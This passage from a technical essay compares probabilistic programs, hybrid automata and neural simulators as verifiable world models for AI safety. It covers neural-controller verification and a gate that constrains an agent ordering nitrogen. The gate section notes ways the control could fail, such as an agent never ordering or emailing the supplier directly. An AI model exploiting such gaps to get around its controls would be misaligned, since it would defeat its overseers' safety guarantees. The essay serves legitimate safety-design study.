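A probabilistic program is ordinary code that can also draw random values. A model of a lorry fleet might draw a breakdown rate, use it to simulate which trips fail, and add 12 hours to each of those trips. The modeller then enters what happened, such as three breakdowns in 600 trips, and an inference algorithm finds which rates fit the record. A Petri net has no built-in inference, so someone has to estimate its rates separately.

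Dalrymple and colleagues consider these programs a promising way to express world models, partly because language models can write them. Language models trained on human code tend to write readable programs, but making the programs' predictions accurate is harder. The 2025 paper *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* uses language models to gather relevant background knowledge and build a program for an unfamiliar situation, then compares the results with human reasoning.

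The main weakness of probabilistic programs is that it is hard to prove things about them. Sequential Monte Carlo, a common inference method, approaches the right answer as it gets more computing time, but any finite run gives only an estimate. Programs that mix chance with choices whose probabilities are unknown have another problem, because the order of the steps can affect what is guaranteed. If a person calls heads or tails before a fair coin lands, the call is right with probability one half, whatever the person does. If the person can see the coin first, the probability can be anything from zero to one. Swapping two lines of such a program can therefore change the guarantee, even if neither line mentions the other, so two teams joining their programs would have to agree on the order. ARIA reported in March 2024 that researchers had found a way to combine chance and choice without this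 problem, but were still discussing how to name the unknown choices and whether doing so would help in practice.

### Hybrid automata

A hybrid automaton is a hybrid system of the kind described earlier, with modes and jumps but no probabilities. For example, a thermostat has a heating mode, in which the room warms up, and jumps to its "off" mode at 21 °C. The main argument for hybrid automata is that verifiers for them already exist. One is KeYmaera X, a theorem prover that *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies to a car steered by a neural network. Others compute a set that contains every state the system can reach in a given time. If that set doesn't overlap the unsafe region, the system is safe for that long.

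*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compared four tools of this second kind on 12 problems with neural controllers. In one problem, a drone with 12 state variables has to settle at a target height within five seconds. One tool proved this in 33 seconds. Another split the starting states into 1,024 groups and took 58 minutes. A third succeeded only when the starting range of each position and velocity was 100 times narrower. These tools avoid the enormous grid described earlier by following only the states reachable from a small starting region, so their proofs don't cover a drone that starts outside that region or what it does after the five seconds.

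Joining hybrid automata multiplies their numbers of modes. *A Cegar-centric Bounded Reachability Analysis for Compositional Affine Hybrid Systems* (2025) tests tools on objects that move across grids, with one mode per cell. Five objects on three-by-three grids have 9⁵ = 59,049 combinations of cells, and a tool that explored the joined automaton failed on the hardest case. The paper's new tool performed better.

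Hybrid automata only partly compete with open-systems models, since an engineer can build a model as an SDCPN and translate it into a stochastic hybrid system. But the tools in the competition prove that an event cannot happen, rather than that its probability is below ε.

### Neural simulators

Google DeepMind released Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) describes it as a real-time simulator with sound, physics and natural human motion. A user describes a scene in words, moves through it, and can change the weather or add people while it runs. Runway's GWM Worlds 2, from September, is similar. These systems appeal because they can simulate many kinds of scene without anyone having to write equations for falling snow or a crowded station. Google DeepMind sees such simulated worlds as places to train and test AI agents before they act in the real world. Waymo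 had already built a driving simulator on the previous version, according to the encyclopedia entry *Genie (world model)*.

Google DeepMind's product page, *Genie 4*, also lists limitations. Objects can change or drift as a simulation runs, simulations of real places are not perfectly accurate, and interactions among several independent agents remain a research problem. According to the page, continuous interaction lasts about a minute. A Chinese news report, *谷歌发布新一代世界模型Genie 4，加强物理AI技术布局* (喻琰, 2026), says that scenes stay consistent for about two minutes, twice as long as before.

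### The six tests applied

| Test | Open-systems models | Probabilistic programs | Hybrid automata | Neural simulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of systems | Wide, but split among formalisms | Very wide; unknown choices need extra theory | Physics, events and ignorance; chance needs an extension | Anything a camera could film |
| Ease of composition | Good within one formalism | Good for software, awkward for shafts and pipes | Good for a few parts | Poor |
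| Guarantees that survive composition | Several | Few | Several | None |
| Size that can be checked | Up to 10⁹ states in special cases; no proof method yet for SDCPNs | Small finite programs; otherwise estimates | About 12 variables with a small neural controller | None |
| Legibility | Good for the diagrams, poor for the theory | Good for programmers | Good until the parts are joined | Poor |
| Match to the world | Needs measurements and a full list of ports | Learns from data most easily | Needs measurements | Often realistic, with no known error bound |

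Probabilistic programs are awkward for modelling physical components such as shafts and pipes. Code computes outputs from inputs, so the modeller has to decide which variables are inputs and which are outputs, a choice that a bond graph leaves open.

Hybrid automata preserve guarantees as well as open-systems models do, because assume-guarantee reasoning and Lyapunov functions work for them too. Open-systems models have the narrower advantage that some of their guarantees, such as passivity and fixed token totals, can be established by checking a matrix, without searching through the states.

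Neural simulators compose poorly because each one generates a complete scene. Separate simulations of a tank and a lorry, for example, have no interface through which an engineer could connect them. The output is pictures and sound, with no variable for the pressure inside the tank, so an engineer can't specify a limit on that pressure. People can easily watch the output, but they can't see why the simulator produced it. Testing a controller in a simulator can still reveal faults, but passing those tests is weak evidence that the controller will work in reality unless someone knows how closely the simulator matches real conditions.

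For one small machine with a neural controller, hybrid automata are the best choice today, since their tools have already produced proofs for such machines. Open-systems models are more useful when a system has many parts that different teams maintain.

### People and markets

Social systems have no conserved quantity that plays the role of energy. In a market, we could call the price an effort and the goods sold per hour a flow, and their product would be money per hour. But a rumour can halve a share price without anyone supplying anything, so no stored quantity limits the change. Payments do conserve money, since each one takes from one account what it adds to another. In a Petri net, the total money in all accounts is therefore an invariant until a bank makes a loan, which creates a new deposit. We can use an invariant to show that a payment system never loses money, but not that customers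 won't all withdraw their savings on the same day.

Any of the written models can treat a person as a set of possible actions. VerticalCAS, one of the competition problems, does this for a pilot who receives instructions from a collision-avoidance system. For a basic instruction to climb, the pilot may accelerate upwards at 6/24, 7/24 or 8/24 of the acceleration of gravity. Sasaki and colleagues report that two tools proved an aircraft descending at 22.5 feet per second towards another was safe if the pilot always chose the middle acceleration. The same tools found a near-collision if the pilot always made the worst choice, which differed from the middle one by 1/24 of gravity.

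A bank or a ministry has far more options than a pilot following an instruction. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that hand-written models of human users, ecosystems or the world economy may not be accurate enough, and would use learned models instead. They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, accurate models of the world must be possible. That doesn't mean people could read those models or prove things about them. To cause harm, an AI needs only one plan that works, but a safety proof has to cover everything people might do in response.

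Of the written models, probabilistic programs can probably represent people most fully, because they can describe what a person believes as well as what the person does. Neural simulators can show a convincing crowd, but Google DeepMind lists the interactions that make a crowd or a market hard to predict among their limitations.

### Connections that change

Customers switch suppliers and firms merge, so the wiring diagram of an economy doesn't stay fixed. Machines can change their connections too, and port-Hamiltonian theory can handle some of these changes. Suppose a machine has several possible wirings, each with its own J and R but the same stored energy H. In every wiring,

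dH/dt ≤ yᵀu

so the energy limit survives any sequence of switches, provided that no switch raises H. Take two rotors, each with inertia 0.5 kg m², one turning at 4 rad/s and the other at rest. When a clutch joins them, they share the momentum and turn together at 2 rad/s. The stored energy falls from 4 J to 2 J, and the rest becomes heat.

Connecting a new part raises the energy limit by the amount of energy the part already stores. If someone couples a flywheel holding 50 J to the earlier motor, the limit rises from 9 J to 59 J, and the motor's rotor can reach about 15 rad/s instead of 6. A model that permits new connections therefore has to limit how much energy the new parts contain.

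In 1999, Gerardo Escobar, Arjan van der Schaft and Romeo Ortega used port-Hamiltonian models for power converters, whose switches are known in advance. A more general theory would let events rewrite the port graph, an idea that came up briefly at ARIA's 2024 meeting.

Event-based models offer another way to represent change. In ARIA's gas-supply example, the supplier can hire a tanker when three or more orders are waiting and no tanker is idle. One transition creates a token for the hired tanker, and another destroys it when demand falls. The diagram stays the same while the fleet changes. A customer's token could likewise include the supplier's name, so that switching suppliers would change the data but not the diagram.

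This flexibility has drawbacks. Once the supplier can hire tankers, their number is no longer constant, and it may grow without limit unless hiring is capped. The modeller also has to anticipate each kind of change. For example, if a customer starts making its own nitrogen, the net needs a new transition.

An AI that creates connections is harder still. If each of the 435 pairs of parts in the earlier 30-part plant might be connected or not, there are 2⁴³⁵, or about 10¹³¹, possible wirings. No controller could be safe in all of them. It is more practical to block most connections physically or with verified software, then model the few that remain possible.

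### A neural controller as a component

A neural controller with fixed outputs fits into a wiring diagram like any other program. The verifier starts with a set of possible states, bounds the network's outputs for them, computes which states the plant can reach before the next sensor reading, and repeats.

The bounds cause most of the difficulty. Let r(x) be a neuron that outputs x − 5 when that is positive and 0 otherwise. If x lies between 4 and 6, r(x) lies between 0 and 1. The expression r(x) − r(x) is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only the ranges would compute a range of −1 to 1. Real networks contain many partial cancellations of this kind. Better tools track how the outputs depend on the state, but some error remains and carries into the next round. In a problem where a cart balances a pole, the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so ten seconds take 500 rounds. Only one tool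 succeeded, and only after each starting range was reduced to 40 per cent of its original size.

The networks in the competition are also tiny, with no more than a thousand neurons each. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) names scale as a current challenge in verifying neural networks, along with the narrow range of properties the methods can express. Training can make a network easier to verify. For a robot steering around an obstacle, one tool took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained to tolerate small errors in its readings. ARIA's participants wanted to go further and have the verifier produce a training signal, so that the network learns to be verifiable.

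### An agent with open-ended actions

VerticalCAS chooses among nine instructions once a second, which gives 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible sequences in ten seconds. A language model that writes 100 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible messages. A controller with a continuous output has infinitely many possible actions, but a verifier can treat a whole range of them at once because, for example, a slightly larger valve opening has a slightly larger effect. Messages are harder to group this way because changing one word in a command can delete a database. A message's effect also depends on who reads it or which program runs it, and it may start another agent or open a new connection, so nobody can write down a full list of the actions in the set A from the formal definition of a world model.

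One solution is to leave the language model unverified and restrict what it can do. Suppose an agent manages the 54-unit nitrogen tank, and its only action is to request a load of 12 units. A small program, the gate, approves a request only if the liquid in the tank plus the loads already on order comes to at most 41 units. After an approved order the total is at most 53, so the tank never fills up. In the model, the agent is a source of arbitrary requests, so this holds whatever the agent does and however large its network is.

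The gate can't make the agent order nitrogen in time. An agent that never requests any passes every check while the tank runs dry, so the gate also needs a rule that automatically places an order when the tank falls to 15 units. With enough such rules, the gate becomes the controller and the agent only improves on its decisions. That is acceptable for a gas supply, but a short list of permitted actions could remove most of the value of an agent that negotiates contracts or writes software. Even with such a list, the proof would fail if the agent could email the supplier directly.

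### A learned simulator that proposes and a formal model that checks

These models have different strengths, so they could be used together. A learned simulator can explore many situations quickly and generate a plan, and a formal model can check the plan before anyone carries it out. An error in the simulator may lead to a bad plan or a missed good one, but it can't make the checker accept an invalid proof.

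Parts of this arrangement already exist. In a robotics experiment with Genie 4, the language model Gemini 4 Argon divides a task into steps and sends them as captions to Genie, which simulates a robot carrying them out. 喻琰 quotes Tejas Kulkarni, a research director at Google, as expecting more "hybrid world models" in which Gemini writes code and text and Genie simulates the result. The experiment includes no proof that the plan is safe. A formal model would have to provide one, for example by checking that no step brings the robot's arm within reach of a person.

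The simulator can also help test the formal model. If it shows a forklift entering a corridor where the formal model allows none, an engineer should find out which is right. The check may take an hour and find only a simulator error, but it may also reveal a real hazard that nobody had listed.

A proof then covers the chosen plan in the formal model, for the stated starting conditions and length of time. Extending the proof to the real system requires measuring how closely the model matches it. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* proposes a certificate that reports both how well the agent meets its specification and how good the abstraction is. As in the earlier calculations, a small error at each step can build up over a long run and exceed ε.

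The important gap is between the formal model and the real warehouse. An engineer can easily compare the formal model with a simulator millions of times, but the result bounds the risk only in the simulator. A bound for the real warehouse needs data from the warehouse, including evidence that the cameras measure the robot's position correctly. If the simulator and the formal model are both based on recordings made on days without forklifts, comparing them won't reveal that forklifts are missing from both.
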